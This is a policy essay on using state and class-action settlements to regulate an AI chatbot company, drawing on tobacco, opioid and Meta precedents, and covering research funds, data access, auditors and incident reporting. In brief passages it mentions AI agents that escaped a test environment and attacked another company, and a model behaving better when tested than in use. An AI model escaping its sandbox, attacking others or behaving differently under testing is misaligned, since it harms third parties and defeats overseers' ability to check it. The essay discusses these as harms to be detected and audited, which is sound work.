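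A Facebook settlement came closer to the limit of what courts allow. Facebook's Beacon feature had shown users' purchases to their friends without proper consent. About $6.5 million of the $9.5 million settlement went to a new foundation for online privacy, and users got nothing. A Facebook executive sat on the foundation's three-member board. The appeals court approved the settlement, and in *Marek v. Lane* (2013) the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with that decision but wrote separately that the Court might need to clarify the limits on such awards in a later case. The unanswered questions he listed included whether a settlement may create a new organisation, how a judge should choose among existing ones, and how closely an organisation's aims must match the interests of the class.

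The Court took up the subject in *Frank v. Gaos* (2019) but did not decide it. Google had passed users' search terms to the websites they visited, and it settled for $8.5 million. About $5.3 million of that was for six universities and non-profit groups. None was for the 129 million class members, whose shares would have been about four cents each. The Court sent the case back because nobody had checked whether the plaintiffs had suffered a concrete harm. Justice Clarence Thomas would have rejected the settlement because it gave the class nothing. The parties later agreed to a $23 million settlement with payments to people who filed claims.

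Appeals courts have since ruled both ways. One threw out a $5.5 million Google settlement in 2019, partly because Google had ties to some of the recipients. Another approved a $13 million settlement in 2021 over data that Google's Street View cars had collected from home wireless networks. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York let a settlement with the student loan company Navient create a new charity to advise borrowers, one of the issues Roberts had raised.

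The largest example was unplanned. In 2010 the federal government agreed to pay $680 million to Native American farmers who had been refused farm loans, but far fewer people filed claims than the lawyers had predicted, leaving about $380 million. After further payments to the claimants, $266 million went into a new trust for Native American agriculture, which has to spend everything within 20 years. An appeals court allowed this in 2017, over a dissent.

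Under these rulings, a fund for the example company's fraud victims could probably use unclaimed money for research on stopping scams, but a judge would be unlikely to let it pay for research on superintelligent systems. In a copyright case like *Bartz*, almost no AI safety research would qualify.

### The foundation Meta announced

When Meta settled with the states in August, it announced that the agreement would "establish an independent social media research foundation" (Meta, 2026). The company would share data from users who consented, so that researchers could study teenagers' well-being. Scientific American and other news outlets described the foundation as part of the settlement.

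It does not appear in the settlement. PPC Land looked for it in the agreement, the consent judgment, the definitions and the exhibits, and found nothing. Meta may still create it, or may have promised it in a document that nobody has published. But no state can ask Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enforce a sentence in a press release, and Meta can decide alone who runs the foundation, what it receives and when it closes. (If the foundation never appears, a state could argue that the announcement misled consumers, which would be an odd way to get a research programme.)

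The omission matters because the evidence behind the settlement is thin. PPC Land points out that studies linking social media to psychological harm in teenagers are mostly correlational, and that researchers disagree about the size of any effect. The agreement does not explain why it sets the daily limits at the levels it does. Meta could test them better than anyone by comparing teenagers under different limits, but the agreement does not require it to.

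The states could pay for research themselves, although PPC Land doesn't list it among the suggested uses. Only California has a fixed reserve, which sets aside $50 million of the state's payment in each of the first two years for its attorney general to spend on grants or consumer relief. A few million dollars of that would pay for a serious study of whether the limits work, provided Meta supplied the data.

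### Which AI research fits a settlement

Whether a settlement can pay for a piece of AI research depends on how close it is to the harm in the complaint.

| Research | Closest legal claim | What a court could approve | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effects on users**: do chatbots raise the rate of crises, and for whom? | Suits over mental-health harm | A settlement term, a cy pres award, or possibly part of an abatement order after a trial | The company's data |
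| **Counting incidents**: crises, scams, escaped agents | Any suit over the incidents counted | A settlement term or part of an abatement order | A legislature, to make rivals report too |
| **Evaluation methods**: tests that find a danger before release | Suits over false safety promises or unsafe testing | A settlement term, if the tests cover the alleged harm | The company's consent to tests of unreleased models |
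| **Alignment of future systems**: making more capable AI do what people intend | Suits over loss of control, such as California's | A settlement term in that kind of suit; elsewhere, probably not | The company's consent, or public money |

How closely alignment research relates to the harm depends on the case. It has little connection to a lawsuit by a teenager's family over a conversation about suicide. But California's complaint concerns agents that left a test environment and attacked another company, and research on keeping agents under control addresses that harm directly.

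An attorney general's settlement can also include a wider range of terms than a class action settlement. The Supreme Court held in 1986, in a case about the Cleveland fire department, that a consent judgment may provide broader relief than the judge could have ordered after a trial, as long as it stays within the general scope of the complaint. The money need not benefit a class, and usually no one with a right to object is present. If the example company agreed in a child-safety case to fund alignment research, a judge might well sign the order.

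Whether the states should ask for that is a separate question. Funding research on future systems would use the claims of people already hurt to protect other people, and the residents whose injuries gave the state its bargaining power would get no vote. But potential victims of a catastrophe cannot sue before it happens, so they depend on someone else's case. Spending a small share of the settlement on this research seems defensible if the complaint alleges loss of control, and hard to justify if it does not.

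Legislatures can also object to how an attorney general directs settlement money. In March 2019 Purdue settled Oklahoma's opioid case for $270 million, and the attorney general, Mike Hunter, arranged for nearly $200 million of it, in cash and medicines, to go to an addiction research and treatment centre at Oklahoma State University. Hunter had not consulted legislators, and that year they passed a law requiring settlement money to go to the state treasury. An attorney general who wants a research foundation should probably get the legislature's approval first, even where the law doesn't require it.

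Without a settlement, only a legislature could fund research on all four subjects or make every AI company report its incidents.

### Why the data matter more than the money

The example company could give researchers something that no grant can buy. On the figures used so far, one person in 1,000 would have a serious crisis each year without the chatbot, and 1.1 in 1,000 have one with it. A study that follows users and similar non-users for a year needs roughly this many people in each group:

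n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is the usual constant for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Each group would need about 1.6 million people. The C8 project, which was very large for such a study, had 69,000 participants in total.

Starting from hospitals is much cheaper. Researchers could ask people who had just had a crisis, and comparable people who had not, whether they used the chatbot. If 30 percent of the population uses it, about 8,000 people in each group would be enough. But lonely or unwell people may turn to chatbots more than others do, which alone could easily produce a difference of 10 percent.

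The company can avoid the problem by running experiments. Suppose it introduces a new safeguard to a random half of its users and to the other half a year later. About 55,000 people in each half would normally have a crisis in that year, 5,000 of them because of the chatbot. If the safeguard prevents a fifth of those 5,000 crises, the first half will have 1,000 fewer than the second, about three times the difference that chance usually produces. The company doesn't see hospital records, so the researchers would have to link some of its data to them or agree on signs of a crisis that appear in the conversations. Companies often release features in stages, but it would be wrong for a company that already knew the safeguard worked to withhold it from half its users.

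Relying on consent, as Meta proposes, distorts the results. If people in crisis are half as likely as others to share their conversations, the data will show about half the true rate of crisis. The settlement could require counts covering all users, without names or text, and require consent only for sharing the conversations themselves.

Someone also has to check that the data are complete. Facebook gave researchers a large set of data on how people shared links, and in 2021 it admitted that the set had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Academics had spent months or years on papers that used the data. Facebook called it a mistake, and it probably was one, but the researchers had no way to find it from the inside. (An Italian academic noticed that the numbers did not match a report the company had published.)

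### $50 million a year

If the states set aside 10 percent of the example company's payment for research, they would have $50 million a year for ten years, the same amount BP's initiative provided. That is an eighth of 1 percent of the company's revenue, so it would have little effect on the company.

It would be a large sum for the field, at least by recent standards. By rough counts, philanthropies spent a little over $100 million on AI safety research in 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year. Both the field and its funding have grown since. In October 2025, OpenAI's foundation said it would commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but did not say how much would go to safety research. AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety.

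So $50 million would buy less in some areas than in others. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, it would support 100 people for a year. The leading companies can pay alignment researchers more than that and already have the best models to study. But no philanthropist can make a company hand over its records, and few companies want to pay for a public count of their own failures. The foundation should therefore spend most of its money on counting incidents and studying effects on users. A reasonable budget would be $15 million for counting incidents, $12 million for effects on users, $8 million for evaluation methods and $5 million for alignment, with $10 million saved. In a case like California's, evaluation methods and alignment could take a larger share.

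The company should pay the foundation directly, as the cigarette makers paid the American Legacy Foundation, and should have no seat on its board. Attorneys general could choose three of the nine directors and the National Academies another three. Those six could choose the last three, including people who had lost money to scams or had a relative in crisis. Attorneys general also have a conflict of interest, because they may want findings that help the next lawsuit. They should therefore vote on the budget but leave individual grants to outside scientists.

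The settlement could add a C8-style panel of three scientists acceptable to both sides to answer the few questions that would decide claims, such as whether a chatbot feature raises the rate of suicide attempts. The company has a reason to agree, since a finding of no link would end a group of lawsuits.

**Conflicts of interest.** Directors and reviewers should hold no shares in any AI company and should not have been paid by one in the past three years. Full disclosure makes more sense for grant recipients, because applying the same rule to them would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. They should disclose the original source of any money they receive. In 2008 the *New York Times* reported that a foundation whose name suggested no link to tobacco had helped to pay for a well-known study of lung cancer screening, and that nearly all its funds came from the parent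 company of the cigarette maker Liggett.

Researchers should be free to publish without the company's approval. The company could have 30 days to point out personal information or details that would help an attacker, and a neutral expert would settle any disagreement. The judge should be able to enforce the duty to supply data, with a daily fine for delay, because a company that dislikes a study could otherwise withhold data until the study runs out of money.

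**Spending or saving.** At a 5 percent return, $50 million a year for ten years would support spending of $25 million a year for about 30 years. That schedule suits research on the Gulf, where oil and fish will still need study in 2040. For AI, most of the money should be spent as it comes in, because research on this year's chatbots will be of little use by then and the decisions it could improve are being made now.

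A count of incidents is the exception, because it becomes more useful with every year it covers and is of little use if it stops. The $10 million saved each year would grow to about $126 million by the end of the payments, enough to fund the count at $15 million a year for another 11 years. The company would have to supply data for all 21 years, and that duty would have to pass to any buyer of the business.

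## Rules on conduct, documents and audits

The example company's duty to supply data for 21 years would be a conduct term, a promise about behaviour that a court can enforce. The tobacco, opioid and Meta settlements all contain such terms. They are harder to police than payments, because it is much easier to check whether a company has paid $9 billion than whether it has stopped aiming its advertisements at teenagers.

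### What the cigarette makers gave up

The *Master Settlement Agreement* gave the companies 150 days to take down their billboards. If a lease had not expired, the company kept paying for it and the state could use the space for anti-smoking advertisements. The companies also had to stop paying for cigarettes to appear in films, television programmes and video games, and stop selling cigarette-branded clothing. Each could keep one brand-name sponsorship a year, but not of a team sport. The Colorado Attorney General's list of the restrictions also includes bans on cartoon characters, on aiming advertising at young people, and on agreements between companies to suppress health research.

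Other clauses limited the companies' political activity. Three industry bodies had to close, including the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies could no longer lobby against certain state laws meant to keep cigarettes from young people, or support federal legislation that would weaken the states' rights under the agreement. They also could not campaign for spending the settlement money on anything unrelated to tobacco or health, though legislatures spent it that way anyway.

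The agreement still allowed many kinds of marketing. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)* lists signs of up to 14 square feet outside shops (even near schools), human figures such as the Marlboro cowboy, and advertisements in newspapers, magazines and shops.

The companies used those gaps. According to the Federal Trade Commission, their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.2 billion in 2003. About $10.8 billion of the 2003 total went on price discounts, mostly payments to shops and wholesalers to sell cigarettes for less. That was about 60 cents for every pack sold, more than the 45 cents by which the largest companies had raised their wholesale price on the day the states signed. Because their prices had risen again since then, the discounts softened the settlement's effect but did not cancel it. They softened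 it for the smokers who cared most about price, including teenagers. Total spending has since fallen to around $8 billion a year, and discounts make up more than four fifths of it.

Magazines were another gap. Charles King and Michael Siegel estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001 that magazine advertisements for the brands young smokers preferred reached more than 80 percent of American teenagers in 2000, an average of 17 times each. California sued R.J. Reynolds under the general ban on targeting young people, and a judge fined the company $20 million in 2002. An appeals court agreed that the company had broken the agreement but ordered that the fine be reconsidered, and the company settled for about $17 million. The general ban was therefore useful, but the state took years to enforce it against one company's magazine advertising.

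The MSA did not cover products that did not yet exist, and Juul never signed it. Juul began selling e-cigarettes in 2015, marketing them with young models and flavours such as mango. By 2019 more than a quarter of high school pupils were using e-cigarettes. The states had to sue again, and by 2023 Juul had agreed to pay them a total of more than $1 billion.

### The documents

Making the tobacco companies' documents public may have done more lasting good than the advertising rules. Some had leaked in 1994, including a 1969 memorandum in which a Brown & Williamson executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." Minnesota then obtained more than 30 million pages for its lawsuit, and its 1998 settlement put them in a public depository. The MSA required the companies to post their documents online until 2010. The American Legacy Foundation paid the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) $15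 million to build a permanent library, which now holds more than 14 million documents.

Researchers have published over a thousand studies based on the documents. One has a clear parallel in AI. In 2005, Pascal Diethelm and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that Philip Morris had used a laboratory it owned in Germany to study second-hand smoke. The laboratory found that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, and the company did not publish most of the work.

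The documents also changed what plaintiffs could prove. Judge Kessler relied on them heavily in her 2006 ruling against the cigarette makers, which ran to more than 1,600 pages. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, which appeared only in late 2017 after years of appeals. Smokers who sued after 1998 no longer had to pay to find all the evidence themselves.

UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened a similar archive for opioids in 2021. Mallinckrodt's bankruptcy supplied about 1.4 million documents, and Purdue is to supply more than 30 million under its bankruptcy plan. The papers have already embarrassed companies besides the drugmakers. In a presentation that came out during Purdue's bankruptcy, the consulting firm McKinsey suggested that Purdue could pay distributors a rebate for each overdose attributed to the pills they sold.

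These archives depend on documents that lawyers have already gathered, and a company that settles early hands over fewer. The California Attorney General's account of the August 2026 terms does not list a public archive, and neither does Meta's.

### A shared record of opioid shipments

A pharmacy that wanted too many opioid pills could split its order among several distributors. If it bought 10,000 a month from each of three, it would look like an ordinary customer to each distributor because none could see the total of 30,000. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration had the combined data but kept it confidential until two news organisations won its release in 2019. The data showed that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012.

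The 2021 agreement requires McKesson, Cardinal Health and Cencora to pay for an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipment data, so that each can see a pharmacy's total orders. The companies must refuse and report suspicious orders, and sales staff may not take part in those decisions. The terms last ten years, with an outside monitor for the first five. Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids and to share its clinical trial data through a project at Yale University.

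When one chatbot maker closes a scammer's account, the scammer can open another with a rival in minutes. No company can solve this problem alone, but a clearinghouse that shared records of accounts closed over fraud would help address it. It would need privacy rules and a way for people to challenge mistakes, and it would miss anyone running an open-weight model at home.

### Meta's product rules

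Meta accepted rules about the product itself. The two-hour daily limit for teenagers covers Instagram and Facebook together, including any second account that Meta detects. Direct messages and videos of 22 minutes or more do not count toward it. The apps must show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use and pause after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Notifications stop overnight and during school hours. The apps will hide like counts from teenagers and remove their access to filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The California Attorney General adds that Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and that an injunction forbids misleading statements about its safety features.

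Parents can relax the limits only for a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and cannot lift the time limit permanently, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Most of the terms last ten years, but Meta has committed to the time limit and the night block for only five, unless its rivals adopt them too.

Evidence for the individual rules varies. Christian Sandvig, who studies the ethics of information technology, thinks the night block has good support, because researchers have found that these apps disturb sleep. He expects almost nobody to choose the optional feed without personalised recommendations (*Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?*, Harvard Gazette). Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, makes a similar criticism in the discussion *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026). She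 notes that the recommendation algorithm stays on by default, so the settlement limits how long teenagers see the feed without changing what is in it.

### Age checks

None of these limits works unless Meta knows who is a teenager. Until now it has mostly relied on the birthday a user typed in. Within a year it must estimate the age of every user in the participating places and sort them into adults, teenagers and children under 13, whose accounts it must delete. The agreement caps the share of minors whom the checks may wrongly classify as adults:

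| Age of user | Method bought from a vendor | Meta's own method, first year | Meta's own method, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **13 to 15** | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| **16 to 17** | 10% | 14% | 10% |

These figures leave out teenagers who trick the system, so the true share who get through will be higher. According to Zweifel-Keegan, New York's social media rules are stricter in places and count inconclusive checks as errors.

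The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the whole agreement is a mistake. EFF (2026) points out that it sets no limit on how many adults Meta may wrongly treat as teenagers, and offers those adults only an appeal. New users who decline a check for two weeks get the teenage version whatever age they give. To enforce the rules, Meta must also monitor adults for signs that they are really teenagers, search the friends of detected children for other children, and match phone numbers and devices to find second accounts. Parents who supervise an account can see the usernames of everyone who messages their child, which could endanger a teenager with an abusive parent.

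The agreement requires Meta to delete data it collects solely for age checks within a "reasonable period" after it learns the user's age, but does not define that period. Meta may not use data on children under 13 for advertising, but it can keep some of that data to train its detection software. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports that the states released their child-privacy claims over the data needed for this training. No clause stops an attorney general from demanding users' data for another purpose, and EFF mentions criminal investigations of abortion as a possibility.

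The states present the age checks as the way to enforce protections that parents asked for. Meta says app stores should verify ages and pass the result to every app. That would spare people repeated checks but move much of the burden from Meta to Apple and Google. EPIC, another privacy group, welcomes the pressure on Meta in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) but wants more done about the company's underlying data practices.

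A cap on misclassified adults and a promise by the states not to use the data for anything else would fix the worst drafting failures EFF has found. Its broader objection is harder to answer, because a company cannot give children a safer product without some way of telling which users are children, unless it gives the safer product to everyone.

### The auditor

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, so Meta can refuse any candidate. The auditor may interview staff and see systems, raw data and internal documents, but not material protected by legal privilege. It can take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, according to Bansal and Hendrix.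 The states must keep the reports confidential, so parents will not be able to read them.

Critics and states disagree about what the auditor will measure. The Alabama Attorney General promises regular assessment of both whether Meta has introduced the features and whether they work. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor who took part in the discussion Hendrix published, read the agreement as covering only whether Meta has introduced them. On that reading, the auditor could confirm that Meta had shown every notice on time without checking whether teenagers felt less compelled to use the app. Cooper thought that the text permits a test of harm but doesn't require one, which leaves the decision to the work plan that the committee and the auditor draw up. She also noted that several terms rely on Meta's own definitions of harmful content.

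### Regulation without a legislature

A settlement can impose rules that a legislature probably could not, because a company that agrees to a restriction has little basis for calling it unconstitutional. In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules against outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. By then, the cigarette makers had already taken down their billboards across the whole state under a settlement. Zweifel-Keegan sees the same pattern with Meta. A court blocked a Virginia law that set a one-hour daily limit for young users, and a federal appeals court struck down a California rule on like counts, but Meta has now accepted versions of both.

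By settling, the states also avoided the risk of losing everything on appeal. As Lawrence pointed out, their legal theory had never reached the Supreme Court. The settlement may also help other plaintiffs. A New Mexico judge had refused to order major changes to Meta's apps partly for fear of disturbing competition, and companies often argue that safeguards are not feasible. Both arguments are weaker once the largest company has agreed to a set of safeguards.

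The objections are about who makes the rules and whom they cover. Platformer, a technology newsletter, argues that overnight notifications to teenagers are a matter for Congress. A statute would cover every company, while a settlement binds the company that signs it, though Meta's tries to recruit its main rivals. Geist (2026) suggests that a Canadian bill could impose similar duties on all the platforms it covers. Lawrence called Meta's settlement a "Trojan horse" that steers regulation toward a system the industry runs itself. In 1994 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies, recommended such systems only where the agency has the expertise to audit them. A rotating committee of six state offices is a weak substitute for an agency with that expertise. Lawrence also expects Meta to tell future courts that it met its duties under the agreement and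 owes nothing more.

Sandvig worries that the public will think the problem is solved, which would make a law harder to pass. The tobacco settlement did not prevent a law, but nobody can tell whether it delayed one. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes in 2009, 11 years after the MSA, and that law put several of the agreement's marketing limits into federal regulation. In Meta's case, Tennessee's attorney general used the announcement to argue for a federal children's safety law.

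On balance the states were right to accept the settlement terms, since courts kept striking down laws that would have imposed them. The case for getting rules through a settlement would be weaker where a legislature can lawfully pass them, as it can with most of the useful rules for AI. States can require companies to report accidents with little First Amendment difficulty, though a company might argue that a duty to publish its own assessments is compelled speech.

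### Equivalents for AI

Cooper pointed out that Meta's agreement does not cover AI chatbots, even Meta's own. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement still puts AI developers on notice to have a plan for children now. Terms for an AI company could borrow from all three settlements.

**Internal safety tests** are the closest equivalent to the German laboratory's studies. AI companies publish reports on new models, but they choose which tests to describe. A settlement could require the company to deposit every safety test in an archive that opens to the public after a year, with an outside expert removing anything that would help someone build a weapon. A company may run fewer tests if it knows they will become public, so the settlement also has to specify a minimum set. The cigarette makers routed some research through their lawyers to claim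 privilege, and a clause like Meta's, which limits the auditor to unprivileged material, would give an AI company a reason to do the same.

**Incident reports** are already required in California, where a 2025 law gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million. That law covers dangers such as losing control of a model, and a settlement could add suicides, other serious crises and large frauds. If Congress later overrode state AI laws, a reporting duty in a consent judgment would be more likely to survive than those laws, although the company could ask the judge to change it. The states could also copy the MSA's clause and forbid the company to support a federal law that overrides state ones.

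**Staff who report problems** need protection from contracts that restrict what they can say, as well as from dismissal. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, testified in Mississippi's tobacco case in 1995, and the company sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement. It dropped the suit only as part of the 1997 national deal. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

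**Limits for minors** would have to differ from Meta's. If teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, as OpenAI says, a two-hour cap would affect only the heaviest users. Rules on the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it claims to have feelings for a teenager or alerts a parent when the teenager talks about suicide, would matter more. Age checks would also misclassify many users. If 5 million of the example company's users are aged 13 to 15 and 3 million are 16 or 17, the company would treat 450,000 teenagers as adults at the error rates Meta may have with a vendor's method. If it also misjudged 5 percent of its 92 million adult users, it would treat 4.6 million of them as children.

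**Outside testing** is the one item that leading AI companies have already accepted in some form. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29. (Arnold & Porter (November 2026), in *What's In A Name?*, explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

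The accord has a wider reach than any settlement so far, since it covers six companies and nobody had to sue them, but it is harder to enforce. Meta's auditor for teenage safety needs the states' approval and works under a court's judgment, while a company that neglects a voluntary audit only breaks a promise. A state might argue that the promise was deceptive under its consumer protection law, but it would have to bring a new case. Another problem is that the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. A settlement could turn the same commitment into a court order with little extra burden on a company that had already accepted it.

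### Four terms for the example company

The four terms do not include limits for minors because the complaint against the example company concerns crises and fraud among users of every age. A state suing over harm to children would need those limits as well.

**The company should report serious incidents within 15 days**, identifying them by signs of a crisis or a fraud that both sides agree on in advance. The auditor can check the company's list against an independent one. Suppose the company reports 800 crises in a quarter, while hospitals, families and lawyers have transcripts of 100, of which 60 are on the company's list. This suggests that the company is reporting about 60 percent of cases and that the true total is around 800 / 0.6, or 1,333. That estimate is probably too low, since the worst cases are likely to appear on both lists. Missing a case is not always a breach, because some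 people give no sign in their conversations. But if the 40 missing transcripts contain the agreed signs, either the company's detector is faulty or the company is hiding cases.

The company would have to deposit every safety test in the archive. Each year the auditor would draw 60 tests at random from the logs of the computers that ran them and check whether each one is in the archive. If the company had withheld 5 percent of its tests, the auditor would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one missing. The auditor would need direct access to the logs, because a list prepared by the company could leave out the same tests.

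**Testers chosen by the states should examine each major model before release.** Launching a model without their dated report would be an obvious breach. It is harder to notice when a company quietly changes a model after launch, or when a model behaves better during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, and researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars on the road. The testers should therefore also put the same questions to the chatbot every week through ordinary paid accounts, under names the company does not know.

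**Protect staff and contractors who go to the auditor or a state.** The company would send the auditor every severance agreement, so the auditor could see any clause that pays people to stay silent. The auditor would offer a private interview to everyone who leaves a safety team. If the company dismissed someone within a year of their making a report, it would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Former employees are most likely to know if the company has breached the other three terms.

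Unlike Meta's auditor, this one should serve for as long as the terms last. It should also publish a summary of each report. The agreement should set the fines in advance. If hiding an incident saves the company $30 million in lawsuits and the auditor discovers six out of ten hidden incidents, the fine for each one found has to exceed $50 million before hiding incidents costs more than reporting them.

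## Checking whether a settlement worked, and the alternatives

The auditor in the example company's settlement can tell the states whether the company keeps its promises, but that does not show whether the chatbot is hurting fewer people or whether its victims have received any money. A settlement can change a company's conduct without reducing the harm. American doctors wrote fewer opioid prescriptions every year after 2012, under pressure from regulators, insurers and the lawsuits, and by 2023 the yearly number had halved. Yet yearly overdose deaths rose from about 41,500 in 2012 to about 108,000 in 2022, because users had moved to heroin and then fentanyl.

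### Who got the money

The tobacco settlement paid smokers nothing, and the opioid settlements, apart from Purdue's, pay almost nobody who became addicted. Engstrom and Rabin see this as a drawback of letting governments sue in the victims' place. Such suits cannot compensate victims, though they may deter companies.

The states were compensated unevenly. In *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, Viscusi and Hersch (2010) divided each state's share of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) money by its share of the states' smoking-related medical costs. A ratio of 1 means a proportionate payment. Indiana's ratio was 0.58 and Arizona's was 2.85. New York had 15.2 percent of the costs and California 8.6 percent, but each received about 13 percent of the money. Alabama's ratio was 1.08, even though it had refused to sue because its lawyers thought the case was weak. States with higher cigarette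 taxes did better, perhaps because their attorneys general had demanded more before signing.

Governments may not have lost money overall. Viscusi estimated that in 1995 each pack of cigarettes added 58 cents to the country's medical bills but saved $1.26 in pensions and 24 cents in nursing-home care, because smokers died younger. With smaller items included, the public saved a net 32 cents a pack. Mississippi called this kind of reasoning "utterly repugnant to a civilized society". An AI settlement should specify which costs it repays, and how the states will measure them, before anyone divides the money.

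### What the settlement did to smoking

Fortune (2026) reported that adult smoking fell from 42 percent in the mid-1960s to 9 percent in 2025. The rate was about 24 percent when the states signed the MSA, so it fell by about 0.55 percentage points a year both before and after the settlement. In proportional terms, the decline sped up from under 2 percent a year to more than 3 percent. The long-run trend can therefore be read as showing either that the settlement sped up the decline or that it made no difference, so economists have looked for the effect of the sudden price rise in November 1998.

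Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, modeled people's decisions to smoke using a national sample from 1990 to 2002. They estimated that by 2002 the settlements had cut smoking rates by 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20 and people over 65, and by 5 percent among those in between, mostly by raising cigarette prices. That is a little under 1.5 percentage points overall, close to the entire drop in adult smoking from 1998 to 2002 but only about a tenth of the drop since 1998.

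Smoking during pregnancy fell much less than the 7 to 21 percent that earlier research implied. *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking* (Levy and Meara, 2005) compared about 10 million births before and after a 21 percent rise in cigarette prices. According to NBER's *Did the 1998 Master Settlement Affect Prenatal Smoking?* (2011), prenatal smoking fell by 0.3 percentage points from about 13 percent, a proportional fall of roughly 2 percent. The drop was twice as large among pregnant teenagers. Prices rose everywhere at once, so the researchers had no unaffected comparison group and had to assume that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued.

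Other estimates of how smokers respond to price also vary widely. *The association between smoking behaviors and prices and taxes per cigarette pack* links a $1 price rise between 2000 and 2019 to a smoking rate 0.52 percentage points lower. By that estimate, the 45-cent rise would correspond to a drop of about a quarter of a point. A study published by the Cato Institute found that a 10 percent price rise cuts adults' cigarette consumption by only 0.65 percent. If that held in 1998, the 21 percent rise cut their consumption by about 1.4 percent. *The Effects of Increases in Cigarette Prices on Cigarette Consumption Among Smokers* (2015) found that smokers over 50 barely responded to price. This is hard to reconcile with the large effect Sloan and Trogdon found among people over 65, although the 2015 study measured how much smokers smoke and Sloan and Trogdon measured whether people smoke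 at all.

The lowest of these estimates implies that the settlement cut adult smoking by about a quarter of a percentage point, or some 500,000 people, and the highest implies a cut of nearly 3 million. The companies may also have raised prices partly out of opportunism. *Public policy and market competition* found that prices rose more than expected after the MSA and could not rule out collusion among the companies.

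Later policies make the settlement's lasting effect harder to isolate. In Minnesota, a pack cost 76 cents more in 1999, the year after the state's own settlement, according to *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases*. Federal and state taxes have since added $3.87. Comprehensive bans on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars have also spread, from no states in 1998 to more than half now.

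Messer, Pierce and colleagues (2024), in *Cigarette smoking decline among US young adults from 2000 to 2019*, tried to separate these influences by ranking the 24 largest states on cigarette prices and tobacco control spending. By 2018–2019, 5.6 percent of people aged 18 to 24 smoked in the lowest-ranked third of states and 6.5 percent in the highest-ranked third, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither a state's prices nor its spending had a significant effect once the model allowed for the national trend.

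This result does not show that the 1998 price rise failed, because the effect of a rise in every state would be part of the national trend. It counts more against the view that the states' failure to spend tobacco money on prevention did young people serious harm. But earlier studies of younger teenagers did find that state spending helped, and national advertising such as the "truth" campaign may have reached the states that spent nothing.

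### Why overdose deaths fell

The U.S. overdose death rate fell by almost 30 percent between 2022 and 2024, mostly because fentanyl killed fewer people (SHADAC, *U.S. Overdose Death Rate Dropped Nearly 30% in Two Years*). Deaths then fell from 81,313 in 2024 to a provisional total of 69,973 in 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures*). The latest estimate is a 12 percent fall in the year to March 2026, although deaths rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

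Payments from the national settlements began in 2022, so the timing is consistent with the money having helped reduce US overdose deaths. But opioid deaths in Canada fell by about 17 percent in 2024 without a comparable flow of settlement money, and US homicides also fell sharply in these years. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) summarises a Johns Hopkins white paper that draws parallels between overdoses, homicide and Covid. If several of these trends share a cause, it is unlikely to be grants for addiction treatment.

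Researchers have proposed several other explanations for the decline in overdose deaths. Fentanyl may have become scarcer or weaker, which would account for the Canadian figures. Many of the people at greatest risk have died, and fewer young people are starting to use drugs. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Drug overdose deaths declined in 2025* that experts generally credit naloxone and fentanyl test strips, which settlement money can buy.

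Michigan's local governments had spent only $38 million of their opioid settlement money by December 2025, but that would buy 950,000 boxes of naloxone at around $40 for a box of two doses. Even a small, well-chosen purchase could have saved many lives, so slow spending alone does not show whether the settlement worked.

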